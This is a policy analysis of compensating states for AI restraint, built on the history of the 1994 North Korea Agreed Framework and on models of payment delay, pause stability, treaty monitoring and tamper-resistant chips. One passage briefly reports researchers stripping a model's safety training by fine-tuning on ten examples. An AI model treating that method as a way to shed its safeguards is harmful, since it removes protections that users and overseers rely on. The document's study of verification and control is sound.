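A state that agreed to hold back from frontier AI could stop a training run in a day, while the payer might need years to build the data centre or power station it had offered in return. The recipient would therefore get the benefit only if the deal lasted that long. North Korea accepted such terms in 1994. It froze its nuclear plants within a month in exchange for reactors with a target date of 2003, but the builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002.

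### The reactor timetable

IAEA inspectors confirmed in late November 1994 that all five plants had stopped, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. The US deliberately worded its promise more loosely because, its chief negotiator explained, it had not wanted to commit to a specific schedule for the reactors.

The target date of 2003 rested on the assumption that construction would begin in 1995 or 1996. Quinones (2006), a former US diplomat who worked on the agreement, writes in *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)* that nobody revised the date when that became impossible.

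A dispute over the type of reactor took up the first year. South Korea expected to pay most of the bill and insisted on supplying its own version of an American design, while North Korea wanted a reactor that was American throughout. *KEDO* (Aoki, 2017) recounts how the two sides finally agreed on a technical description that left out the reactor's nationality. They signed the supply agreement on 15 December 1995, almost eight months later than planned.

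KEDO then had to negotiate eight further protocols with a country that none of its founders recognised diplomatically. One protocol let KEDO staff enter North Korea on KEDO identity cards instead of passports. In September 1996 a North Korean submarine carrying commandos ran aground on the South Korean coast, and the United States, Japan and South Korea suspended their joint projects with the North until it apologised in December. KEDO broke ground on 19 August 1997 at Kumho, the remote coastal site once chosen for the Soviet reactors. Workers had to build a port, roads and housing and clear four million cubic metres of rock and soil.

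Money caused the next delay. The Asian financial crisis disrupted South Korea's public spending, and KEDO's members did not agree on how to divide the cost until November 1998. KEDO signed the main construction contract in December 1999, more than five years after the freeze began. Smaller disputes followed. North Korea withdrew its labourers in 2001 to demand higher pay, and KEDO replaced them with workers from Uzbekistan. At one point Japanese officials held up work because an environmental report used the Korean name for the sea between the two countries.

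Much of this delay involved no bad faith, and North Korea caused some of it. But North Korea had already stopped its programme, so the delay hurt it. It asked for two conventional power stations and a modernised electricity grid as compensation, and the other side refused. The project would probably have faced more delay had it not collapsed. Aoki notes that the North Korean grid could not have handled even one of the reactors, and that the parties had not settled who would pay for an accident or negotiated the nuclear cooperation agreement that American law required for the main components.

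### The fuel oil

The oil was meant to cover the years of waiting. According to US officials' talking points on the *Agreed Framework*, it would compensate North Korea for the output of its small reactor and the two it was abandoning, which on paper came to 255 MW. Burning 500,000 tonnes of heavy oil a year in an ordinary power station would sustain roughly 220 MW, close to that total. Since only the 5 MW reactor had ever run, the oil more than replaced the electricity North Korea lost in the early years, though it did not replace the plutonium. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported in November 2002 that KEDO's oil had supplied up to 15 per cent of the country's electricity.

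Oil deliveries were irregular for the first three years because KEDO often lacked the money to buy oil, according to GAO's testimony to a congressional committee (Jones 1999, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*). The last shipment for 1996–97 was due by 21 October 1997 but arrived in early December. The Arms Control Association attributes that delay to KEDO's finances and to North Korea's poor facilities for unloading and storing oil.

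The following year began worse. By mid-July 1998, almost nine months into the delivery year, KEDO had shipped 152,000 of the 500,000 tonnes, according to the record of a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998). Senator Craig Thomas, who chaired the hearing, put KEDO's debt at $47 million; a State Department official said $38 million. Other governments had contributed less than the United States had counted on.

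Supplies then became steadier as contributions rose and oil prices fell. Jones counted 1.9 million tonnes delivered by 31 July 1999, at a cost of $222 million. The agreed schedule of 150,000 tonnes in the first year and 500,000 in each later year implies about 2 million tonnes by then. North Korea therefore received nearly all the oil it was owed, but could not rely on when it would come. It told the Americans that it stockpiled oil for this reason, and in June 1999 it had about 110,000 tonnes in storage, some of it in open pits. Quinones instead attributes the pits to repeated breakdowns at the old Soviet-built power stations, which could not burn the oil as fast as it came.

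Late oil deliveries did political damage out of proportion to the oil's cost. Quinones writes that Pyongyang treated the deliveries as a sign of how seriously Washington took its promises, and that by August 1997 North Korean diplomats were warning that their leader was listening more to his generals. In May 1998 the foreign ministry threatened "unpredictably serious" consequences if the United States did not meet its obligations, and North Korea began maintenance work at its reprocessing plant.

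### The inspections that North Korea could postpone

North Korea could also wait to satisfy the IAEA about its past plutonium production until a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete. The supply agreement defined this as the point when the first reactor's containment structure, turbine and auxiliary buildings were finished but its major systems were not yet inside. American officials expected the IAEA to begin verification in about 1999. Each delay to the reactors postponed it, and it had still not begun at the end of 2002.

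North Korea told the agency in 1996 that it would not allow the work to start any earlier. US officials familiar with the negotiations told GAO that North Korea saw the postponement as leverage to make the United States keep its word. This was sensible, because North Korea had already given up production and the answers about its past were one of the few things it still had to trade.

The evidence deteriorated in the meantime. Inspectors needed to measure certain short-lived fission products in the small reactor's old fuel to reconstruct the reactor's history, and those products become harder to detect every year. They also wanted instruments on the liquid waste tanks at the reprocessing plant, because the waste held traces of earlier plutonium separation. North Korea refused both requests as premature, and GAO judged its stance on timing consistent with the agreement. The IAEA warned repeatedly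 that the chance of ever verifying North Korea's declaration "might be lost".

American officials argued that this order of steps protected the side providing the benefits. If North Korea backed out early, it would have gained only some oil and technical help. If it later refused to answer the IAEA's questions, it would be left with the "empty shells" of two reactors, and its programme would have stood still in the meantime. The same order put North Korea at risk, because the main benefits came last. As insurance, it insisted on running its plutonium-separation equipment briefly each month, telling the IAEA that the machines had to stay in working order in case the agreement collapsed.

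### How long a recipient can afford to wait

A simple calculation shows how delay and doubt combine. Suppose restraint costs the recipient 10 a year, and the promised benefit is worth 20 a year once it arrives, after a delay of d years. Let q be the chance that the deal survives any given year. The benefit begins only if the deal survives all d years, which has a probability of q multiplied by itself d times, or q^d. Accepting pays if

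20 × q^d > 10.

With q at 0.9, a delay of six years passes the test (10.6) and a delay of seven years fails it (9.6). At nine years, the interval between the 1994 agreement and its target date, the result is only 7.7. An interim payment can make up the difference. If the payer gives x a year until the main benefit arrives, the recipient breaks even when

x × (1 − q^d) + 20 × q^d = 10,

which gives an x of about 3.7 for a nine-year wait. The fuel oil played this part in the Korean bargain.

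| Delay in years | Chance that the deal lasts until delivery | 20 × q^d | Interim payment needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 14.6 | None |
| 6 | 53% | 10.6 | None |
| 7 | 48% | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 39% | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 14 | 23% | 4.6 | 7.0 |

These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate what the reactors were worth to North Korea. The calculation assumes that the bargain has no fixed end, that its chance of survival is the same every year, and that costs and benefits both stop if it fails. It also assumes that the recipient values a gain in ten years as highly as the same gain today. A recipient that discounted the future by 5 per cent a year could wait only about four and a half years instead of six and a half.

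Some of the assumptions made the Korean bargain look better than it was. Restraint continued to set North Korea back after the deal failed, because the fuel fabrication plant had corroded during the freeze. The deal's chance of survival was also not constant, since late oil deliveries gave North Korea reason to lower its estimate of that chance.

The recipient can also repeat the test each year, so a delivery date that keeps slipping does more harm than one that is distant but fixed. Had the reactors stayed on schedule, North Korea would have been four years from delivery in 1999, and the benefit in the example would have risen to 13.1. Instead the delivery date kept receding, so North Korea got little closer to the reward by waiting. Lengthening the wait from nine years to fourteen nearly doubles the interim payment needed, but the oil stayed at 500,000 tonnes a year.

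### Benefits that lose value during the wait

The reactors would have produced as much electricity if delivered in 2003 as in 1994. But chips and AI models become outdated, so a recipient that waits for them loses value even if it trusts the payer completely.

Suppose the value of promised chips falls by 30 per cent for each year of waiting, a rate chosen only for illustration. A delivery certain to arrive after three years is then worth 20 × 0.7³, or 6.9 a year, instead of 20. The recipient should refuse it, whereas in the earlier example it could have accepted any delay if delivery was certain. If the deal also has a one-in-ten chance of failing each year, the longest acceptable delay drops to about a year and a half.

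Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes the chips hold their value once they arrive. If they kept losing 30 per cent a year, a single shipment could not compensate a state for open-ended restraint, even if it arrived on the first day. With q at 0.9, the chips would bring an expected total benefit of 54, against a cost of 100.

Chips lose value even faster for a recipient that cares about its standing relative to the leader. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a frontier developer's compute doubles every six months. At that pace, a fixed number of chips equal to a tenth of the leader's stock at signing would amount to less than 0.2 per cent of the leader's stock three years later. This would matter much less to a government that wanted the chips to run hospital software than to one that wanted to keep up with the leader.

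Promised models also lose value because free, open models catch up with them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a payer offered a model a year behind its best, the recipient could already get a better one for free. The same would be true of a promise of today's best model if delivery took longer than about four months.

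Such an offer could still be worth something if it came with computing time, technical support or a specialised model with no open equivalent. The gap could also widen if China adopts its draft rule on exporting model weights. Dennis and colleagues suggest keeping the recipient a generation behind to limit the risk of sharing, but for now this also removes most of the recipient's reason to accept.

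### Earlier payment, smaller steps and moving targets

A payer can shorten the wait by choosing benefits it can deliver quickly. Access to a model or to rented computing time can begin within weeks, whereas a new data centre takes much longer. The Korean negotiators also had faster options. In September 1994 the Americans offered two coal-fired power stations to replace the electricity lost in the freeze, but North Korea refused them and held out for oil. Delivering benefits early moves the risk to the payer, which loses the protection that American officials had found in half-built reactors. Early delivery is therefore easiest to justify for modest benefits whose loss the payer could accept.

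Small matched steps divide the risk because the recipient restrains itself a little, the payer delivers a little, and neither gets far ahead. The later Six Party Talks worked this way. From 2007 the United States and other countries supplied heavy fuel oil in return for North Korea freezing and disabling its plutonium plants at Yongbyon, and the United States and Russia delivered everything they had promised for that phase, according to *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (2009).

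But each step also gives either side a chance to stop. In late 2008 North Korea slowed the disabling work because, it said, energy aid was late. The Jerusalem Post's *US ships heavy fuel to NKorea despite slowing of nuclear disarmament* reports that Washington shipped another 50,000 tonnes of heavy fuel anyway. When the process later broke down, neither side had lost much on the last exchange, which is the main merit of the method.

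An AI bargain is easier to divide into matched steps than a reactor bargain was. A reactor produces no electricity until it is finished, but a payer can release computing time or model access month by month, and the recipient can extend a pause on training in the same way. Inspection of past training is the exception, because the evidence may not last. If the parties postponed questions about earlier training runs, they would need to secure the training logs and chip records on the first day. The IAEA sought this kind of early preservation in North Korea and did not get it.

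A payer could keep the benefit from becoming outdated by tying it to current capability instead of promising a fixed quantity. It might guarantee access to a model no more than two months behind its best, or computing time equal to 2 per cent of its own stock. The payer's obligation would then grow with the technology. If its compute doubled every six months, a 2 per cent share would require it to supply four times as much each year as the year before. The recipient would also need some way to check the payer's best model or total stock. A company that kept its strongest system unreleased could satisfy the wording while delivering much less. If both sides paused, a promise tied to the best model would be simpler to keep, since that model would stop changing.

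### How long a pause can hold

The restraint may not last long enough for a slow benefit to arrive. Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop research on capabilities, continue research on safety, and pay for monitoring that might reveal a secret restart. The capability gap stays fixed while both comply, but each country's stock of chips keeps growing. A follower that cheats later in the pause therefore has more compute and reaches the leader's frozen level sooner. In the model, catching up takes 12 months if the follower starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after one year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. The leader has to detect the cheating and respond within that time.

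Monitoring has to be strong enough to deter cheating without becoming too burdensome for either country to accept. Let m be the rate at which monitoring detects a secret advance, in findings per month, and w the number of months available to respond. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a secret advance that goes unanswered, and 1.0 for an open race. Compared with a race, a country therefore gains 2.2 from successful cheating and 1.5 from mutual restraint, and it has no incentive to cheat if m is at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w. Monitoring reduces each country's value by 27m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while w is at least 6.9 months, and w shrinks below that in month 18.9.

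| Case in the model | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| The leader's own chance to cheat also improves as compute grows | 12.4 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

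The dates depend on inputs that Gan chose for illustration, and the paper presents them as conditional limits, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. They can shift a great deal, and with the much higher catastrophe risks of the scenario on which the model draws, cooperation is supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The direction of the effect is more robust, because the time to respond shrinks in every variant that has any at the start. This is a problem for long pauses, such as the five-year one in "Plan A", a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It is also a problem for slow payments, because a data centre promised for the third year would arrive after the baseline pause had stopped being worth keeping.

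Gan's game includes no payment between the countries, but its formulas can include one. If the leader gave the follower a benefit worth 0.1 on Gan's scale only while both complied, and lost the same amount itself, the limit would move from month 18.9 to about month 22. A benefit already handed over would not move the limit, because the follower would keep it whether or not it complied. Early deliveries can therefore persuade a state to sign, but only future payments give it a reason to keep complying.

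Paying the follower in chips it controlled would shorten the leader's time to respond. In the model, a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

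## Benefits the recipient cannot keep, move or convert

A benefit can be worth little to the recipient even if it arrives on time. If the consortium had finished North Korea's reactors, North Korea would have owed the consortium for them, needed foreign fuel to run them and lacked the power lines to use them.

The value of a delivered benefit to a wary recipient depends on its durability, replaceability and convertibility. Durability is how much of the benefit the recipient keeps if relations with the payer end. Replaceability is how easily the recipient could get the same thing from someone else. Convertibility is how far the recipient can move the benefit, sell it or put it to another use, including the use it has promised to forgo. A recipient would like a benefit to be durable and convertible, while the payer would prefer one that it can withdraw and that serves no other purpose. A recipient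 loses less when the payer withdraws a benefit that is easy to replace, but it also gains little from being offered something it could already buy.

### The terms of the reactor supply agreement

KEDO agreed to supply the reactors on credit, according to a White House fact sheet reprinted in USIA's *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995). KEDO would pay for two finished plants, and North Korea would repay the cost of each without interest over the 20 years after its completion. Nothing would be due for the first three of those years, and North Korea could pay in cash or goods.

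Suppose the plants cost $4 billion and North Korea repaid them in 34 equal half-yearly instalments. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the instalments would be worth about $2.3 billion at completion, so the gift would be about $1.7 billion, or 42 per cent of the cost. At 10 per cent, a more realistic rate for a borrower with North Korea's credit, the gift would be 64 per cent. A government that never meant to repay would have valued the plants at their full cost.

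KEDO promised the first load of fuel for each reactor, two years of spare parts and, for the first plant, a year of technical support. After that, North Korea would have had to buy its fuel and parts commercially, with KEDO's help in finding suppliers. A reactor of this type needs fresh fuel every year or two, so North Korea could have kept the plants running only as long as at least one of the few countries that sold the fuel was willing to supply it.

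The agreement also barred North Korea from copying the equipment, sending it abroad without KEDO's consent or reprocessing the fuel, and required it to give up the spent fuel if KEDO asked. GAO reported in 1996 that the US licences held by American companies on the project covered the knowledge needed to license and run the reactors safely, but not the knowledge needed to design or make components or fuel.

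These limits mattered because light-water reactors make a lot of plutonium. The two promised 1,000 MW reactors would together have produced very roughly 400 to 500 kilograms a year, more than the 200 kilograms GAO expected from the two unfinished graphite reactors they were to replace. The plutonium would have been less suitable for bombs, but inspecting it and shipping it out would have required North Korea's continued cooperation. *Verifying the Agreed Framework* (May, Braun and colleagues, 2001) examined several ways to misuse the reactors, including secretly diverting spent fuel and running a reactor in short cycles, and considered what would follow if North Korea abandoned the agreement once it had the reactors.

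North Korea's grid was too weak for the reactors, and the State Department told GAO that the new substations, transformers, towers and high-voltage cables could cost up to $750 million. KEDO refused to pay for them and offered only to help find commercial suppliers. Yet a better grid was probably the most durable benefit KEDO could have provided. It would have served any power station, needed no imported fuel and stayed in place after a dispute, for less than a fifth of the price of the reactors.

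Very little of the project's spending reached North Korea beyond the reactor site. *Obstacles to the KEDO LWR Project* (Jun 2001) describes the site as an independent town that imported virtually everything it needed. The North Korean labourers there earned $110 a month each, or about $22,000 a month for the 200 or so employed before the wage dispute. Their wages were one of the few sums from the project that the North Korean government could spend as it liked, and from 1999 it demanded that they be raised several times over.

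A half-built reactor is nearly worthless to the recipient, so KEDO could apply pressure by slowing construction. After October 2002 it adopted a policy of "invisible slowdown" and cut work to a minimum, according to Brookings (2006). KEDO postponed the second reactor in February 2003, while crews kept lining the first reactor's containment building at a reduced pace. In December 2005 North Korea ordered KEDO's staff out and announced that it would take over the site, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nuclear-security non-profit. North Korea was left with a port, roads, housing and concrete shells.

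North Korea also had a respectable legal claim, but the claim did not get it a working reactor. Its state news agency, KCNA (2005), demanded compensation under the supply agreement's article on non-compliance. Boehm argues in *Decennial Déjà Vu* that the United States never gave a coherent legal reason for ceasing to carry out the agreement.

### Why the fuel oil was better payment

North Korea could burn the fuel oil as soon as it arrived, and KEDO could not take back what it had delivered, though it could stop the next shipment. The 110,000 tonnes that North Korea had in storage in June 1999 would have lasted about 80 days at the agreed rate of supply. North Korea could in principle have bought the same oil on the world market, but it was short of foreign currency.

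North Korea could use the oil for only some purposes because it was heavy fuel oil, the thick residue left after a refinery removes petrol, diesel and jet fuel. Power-station boilers, industrial furnaces and some ships can burn it, but trucks, tanks and aircraft cannot. Still, burning it in a power station could free coal for a factory. Any useful gift has this effect, since it frees resources the recipient would otherwise have used for the same purpose.

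Republican leaders in Congress wanted the United States to offer conventional power plants instead of reactors, according to NTI. Smaller coal plants would have been easier to connect to a weak grid, and North Korea could have run them on its own coal if relations broke down. But it had refused two such plants in 1994, so it evidently cared about more than being able to keep the plants running. Reactors also offered prestige, and South Korea already had them.

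### AI benefits compared with the reactors

The AI benefits on offer vary even more than reactors and oil in how easily the payer can withdraw them, from those it can end immediately to those the recipient keeps for good.

| Benefit | If relations end | Other suppliers | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote model access | Ends at once | Many, except for the newest models | Few, if the owner monitors use |
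| Remote compute | Ends at once | Few outside the United States and China | Training, unless the owner blocks it |
| Chips on the recipient's soil | Keep working for years | Few for the best chips | Training, resale, military use |
| Model weights | Stay for good | Many for open models, none for closed ones | Alteration and further training |
| Cash | Stays | Any donor or lender | Anything on sale, including chips |
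| Promised reactors | Stay, but need imported fuel | None in practice | Plutonium, with difficulty |
| Fuel oil | Stocks last for weeks or months | The world market | Boilers, furnaces and some ships |

Remote services are the easiest benefits to revoke. A recipient that accepts them must therefore trust the payer in every later year, whereas with cash it needs to trust the payer only until the transfer clears. It would also have few alternatives if the payer cut it off. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count that found commercial cloud data centres with the graphics processors used for AI in only 30 countries. The United States and China hosted 49 of the 101 cloud regions that offered these processors.

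A recipient also has to be able to check that it has received what it was promised. It can count money or chips, but it cannot easily check a model it accesses remotely. The owner could quietly substitute a weaker version, slow down the answers or filter more of them than agreed. A promise of military protection is even harder to verify, because only a crisis would show whether the provider meant it.

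Chips and weights avoid much of this uncertainty, but the payer loses control of them. Chips are small and valuable enough to smuggle. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Copying weights is even easier, and their safety training offers little protection. In an experiment Gomes describes, researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own servers, so remote access is also unsafe if it lets customers retrain the model.

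### The choice between lasting payment and safe payment

The properties that make a benefit attractive to the recipient tend to make it dangerous for the payer. The argument has four premises:

1. A recipient values a benefit less if the payer can withdraw it.
2. To avoid that discount, the payer has to put something of lasting value in the recipient's hands.
3. The lasting things that states most want from an AI leader, such as chips and weights, are also inputs to frontier AI.
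4. A recipient that holds those inputs gains more from breaking its promise.

If all four hold, the payer can offer payment that lasts or payment that is safe, but not both.

The claim about what states want is the weakest of these. Hospitals, vaccines and water systems last for decades and cannot train a model. Power lines are nearly as safe, although data centres need them. A poor country might value such things more than chips. A state near the frontier can build its own hospitals and probably would not give up its AI programme for them. The dilemma is therefore worst for the rivals whose restraint matters most.

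The argument leaves out that the power to withdraw benefits is also useful, because only future payments give the recipient a reason to keep complying. The payer wants to be able to withdraw benefits if the recipient cheats, but the recipient fears that the payer will do so for other reasons.

### What civil nuclear aid did to weapons programmes

The best evidence on convertible payment comes from civil nuclear aid. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire weapons, especially if they also faced security threats. He argues that civil aid provides trained people, equipment and material, so a leader who later feels threatened can expect a bomb to cost less. The usual example is India,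 whose 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States.

Several critics disputed the link between nuclear aid and weapons programmes in the same journal a year later. One difficulty is that a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor, so the two could occur together even if the aid had no effect. Matthew Kroenig, one of the critics, argues that sensitive aid, such as help with enrichment or reprocessing, matters more.

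In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepts that these programmes increase a country's technical capacity, but argues that they also attract attention that makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and give the country more to lose from sanctions.

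Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they count different things. Fuhrmann includes research reactors and training, which can be useful long after the supplier has gone. Miller studies power programmes, many of which need foreign fuel and services for decades. Together, their findings suggest that convertible aid is less dangerous when the recipient still depends on the supplier.

AI chips resemble India's research reactor more than a nuclear power programme. They need electricity but no imported fuel, and they can work for years after the last contact with the seller. A payer could still withhold software, repairs and the next generation of chips. The effect would grow each year, but it might build too slowly to stop a single training run.

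### When sharing makes a race worse

Convertible payments could also change the payer's behaviour. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models races between states to develop a dangerous technology. In the model, sharing technology with the state that is behind can intensify the race. A state with little hope of winning has little reason to try hard, and its rival can be careful. Help that closes the gap gives both states more reason to compete.

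A simpler contest model from economics shows the effect in numbers. Suppose the winner of a race gains 100, and each unit of the laggard's effort counts for only a fraction a of a unit of the leader's. If the laggard spends x and the leader spends y, the laggard wins with probability

a × x / (a × x + y).

When each side chooses its best response to the other, each spends 100 × a / (1 + a)². The laggard's expected gain, after subtracting its spending, is 100 × a² / (1 + a)².

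| Laggard's effectiveness (a) | Spending by each side | Laggard's chance of winning | Laggard's net gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 33% | 11 |
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 |

Suppose the leader offers the laggard a benefit worth 10 in civilian use. If the benefit is a remote service that ends when the laggard starts racing, the laggard gets 10 by keeping its promise and 4 by breaking it, so it should keep the promise. If the benefit is a stock of chips that raises a from 0.25 to 0.5, the laggard gets 10 by keeping its promise and 21 by breaking it, because it keeps the chips and races with them. The leader would then need to add a continuing payment worth more than 11 to hold it back. Before the gift, anything above 4 would have been enough.

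The remote service works only if the laggard trusts the leader to maintain it. A laggard that could not resume the race after holding back should refuse the service if it thinks the leader is more than 60 per cent likely to cut it off without provocation.

This contest model leaves out accidents, which are the main reason for wanting restraint. If the gift of chips raises a from 0.25 to 0.5 and the laggard breaks its promise, both sides spend 39 per cent more on the race. If spending more also means taking shortcuts on safety, the gift makes an accident more likely even before either side wins.

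### Chips that enforce their own limits

A chip that could run finished models but could not be used in large training runs would be durable and hard to convert. The most developed proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an AI chip with a second "guarantee processor" attached. This processor lets others verify what the chip has done and will do, and it can block work that breaks agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects the device, which disables itself if someone tampers with it.

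A state paid in chips for its restraint would own the hardware and keep it on its own soil, and the payer would rely on rules built into the chips. Those rules might allow the chips to run hospital software and scientific models but stop them from joining a training run above the agreed size.

FlexHEGs remain a proposal, though some of the technology is already sold. Nvidia's H100 chip can encrypt data while working on it and prove to a remote user that it is running in a protected mode. Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial security designs would be good enough for a treaty. Chipmakers design them to resist attackers weaker than governments, hurry to release their products and often tie the security functions to their own proprietary systems. Open projects such as OpenTitan, which develops security chips whose design anyone can inspect, avoid some of these problems but have limited resources.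 Physical protection is the least mature part, because engineers cannot verify an enclosure as rigorously as they can verify software.

A wary recipient would have to trust both the design and the factory. The US National Security Agency has long been suspected of planting subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, and a hidden flaw in an AI chip could be just as hard to find. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs design the system together and justify each choice. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. In their example, the security might add 5 per cent to the chip's cost, or 10 per cent with duplicate parts. Many likely recipients would belong to neither bloc and would still have to trust the two not to collude.

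Inspectors would also need to test finished chips. If they test a random share p of all chips, the chance of finding at least one of n compromised chips is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Aarne and Petrie give the example of testing one chip in a thousand, which would detect a batch of 1,000 compromised chips 63 per cent of the time. The chance rises to about 95 per cent for a batch of 3,000, but is only 0.1 per cent for a single chip.

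This makes the method much better at preventing secret training than at protecting model weights from theft. A large training run needs many chips, so a recipient that cheated would have to compromise enough of them to risk discovery, while stealing a powerful model might require compromising only one. A payer could therefore supply chips with a training limit more safely than it could put its best model on them.

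The limits would not cover chips that the recipient already owns or buys elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, while intelligence agencies look for secret stocks. This gap is manageable for a country with no advanced chips, but China has a large existing stock and its own chip designers, so limits on newly supplied chips would restrict only part of its compute.

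The payer and the recipient would also disagree about who controls the rules after delivery. Better training methods could make a fixed limit too generous within a few years, so the payer would want to tighten it. It could do this with an operating licence that expires unless someone renews it. But whoever renews the licence could also let it lapse, and Aarne and Petrie warn that a deliberate flaw in that mechanism might let one bloc restrict another's chips unexpectedly. The recipient could then lose the use of hardware on its own soil as easily as it could lose a remote service.

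Aarne and Petrie would require several approvers to agree before the rules change, with a baseline set of rules to fall back on. Making the recipient one of the approvers would prevent the payer from turning off the chips alone, but also from tightening the training limit alone.

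## Dependence on a payer that may fail or change its mind

A payer can break a bargain for reasons unrelated to the recipient's conduct. It may cease to exist, run out of money or change its policy. A private company may also stop supplying the promised goods, even when its government would allow the sale. The Soviet Union changed its policy towards its bargain with North Korea and then collapsed. A change in US policy later helped end the American bargain, and there have since been several more reversals in the AI chip trade.

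### The Soviet turn to Seoul

The Soviet Union abandoned its old Korea policy a year and a half before it dissolved. Its relations with South Korea had improved quickly since 1988, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, hoped for trade and investment from the richer South. He met the South Korean president, Roh Tae-woo, in San Francisco in June 1990, and the two countries soon established diplomatic relations. This broke several explicit promises to North Korea. Kapto (1996), in *Excerpts from Recollections by the Former Soviet Ambassador in North Korea*, recalls that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had given "a Communist's word" on an earlier visit that the Soviet Union would not establish such relations.

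In September 1990 Shevardnadze flew to Pyongyang to consult the North Koreans about recognizing South Korea, which Moscow had already decided to do. Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, refused to see him. Instead, Foreign Minister Kim Yeong-nam read out a memorandum arguing that recognition would by itself cancel the 1961 Soviet-North Korean alliance treaty. He said North Korea would then have to develop weapons to counter the American nuclear weapons in the South and leave the NPT.

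The evidence for this threat is thinner than it looks. *Russia's Policy in the Run-Up to the First North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (Radchenko 2015) also describes it, but relies on Kapto's memoir and points to a Newsweek article of April 1991. North Korea did not carry out the threat at once, but stayed in the NPT and admitted inspectors in 1992. It already had a weapons option before the quarrel, since the small reactor at Yongbyon had been running since 1986. In Kapto's summary, the threat concerned the alliance, not the unbuilt power plant. North Korea apparently saw the reactors as one part of a larger relationship and judged Moscow's reliability by that relationship as a whole.

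From January 1991 the Soviet Union also wanted hard currency at world prices for goods it had long supplied on barter or credit, and North Korea had very little. Until then Moscow had been more generous with weapons than with reactors. Radchenko puts Soviet military aid to North Korea at 1.6 billion roubles in 1986–90, five times as much as in the previous five years. In January 1991 the Soviet foreign ministry, defence ministry and KGB recommended limiting future deliveries to defensive weapons, and Gorbachev agreed in April.

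When Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, North Korea publicly supported them. The coup failed, and Boris Yeltsin's Russian government, which was less patient than Gorbachev's, gradually took over relations with Pyongyang. On 20 September its deputy foreign minister, Georgii Kunadze, demanded that North Korea sign the overdue safeguards agreement. He warned that Russia would otherwise stop work on the nuclear power plant, end all military cooperation and perhaps cut off oil. The North Korean ambassador replied that the agreement was a matter for his country and the IAEA.

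Withholding the power plant was a weak threat because nobody had built any of it. North Korea signed the agreement four months later, but Kunadze's warning was probably not the main reason. Hecker notes that the admission of inspectors coincided with several diplomatic initiatives and the American decision to withdraw nuclear weapons from South Korea.

Nuclear cooperation between Russia and North Korea broke down for lack of money in the early 1990s, and Moscow's 1985 promise to supply reactors lapsed with it. Accounts disagree on the type of reactor promised. Radchenko describes four reactors of the type used at Chernobyl, which use graphite to slow neutrons, while Hecker describes light-water reactors.

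Russia came close to getting a second chance to supply reactors. Aoki writes that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator in 1994, appears to have preferred Russian reactors for the KEDO project. But Japan did not want them nearby so soon after the Chernobyl accident, and South Korea wanted to supply its own. Russia later hinted that it wanted a seat on KEDO's executive board. KEDO refused because Russia was unwilling to contribute significant money.

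An AI company is more likely to disappear than a superpower. If a developer promised a state ten years of model access and then went bankrupt, whoever bought its assets might have no duty to continue the service and no money to run it.

### An election 18 days after the signing

On 8 November 1994 the Republican Party, which was largely hostile to the Agreed Framework, won control of both houses of Congress. Stephen Bosworth, KEDO's first director, later called the agreement "a political orphan within two weeks after its signature".

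The Framework was a political agreement between two governments, and President Clinton never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. Ratification requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. With all senators present and 47 Democrats in the new Senate, it would have needed at least 20 Republican votes. Avoiding that vote let the freeze begin within weeks, but meant that Congress had never committed itself to the bargain and had to vote on its funding every year.

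The administration began by asking for too little. In January 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress that he expected the United States to pay $20 million to $30 million a year, which Aoki calls a vast underestimate. At the average price that KEDO paid up to mid-1999, a full year's oil cost about $58 million. The United States asked other governments to cover the difference. The European Union agreed to pay $15 million a year for five years and received a seat on KEDO's board. Even with smaller contributions from other countries, the oil fund fell short.

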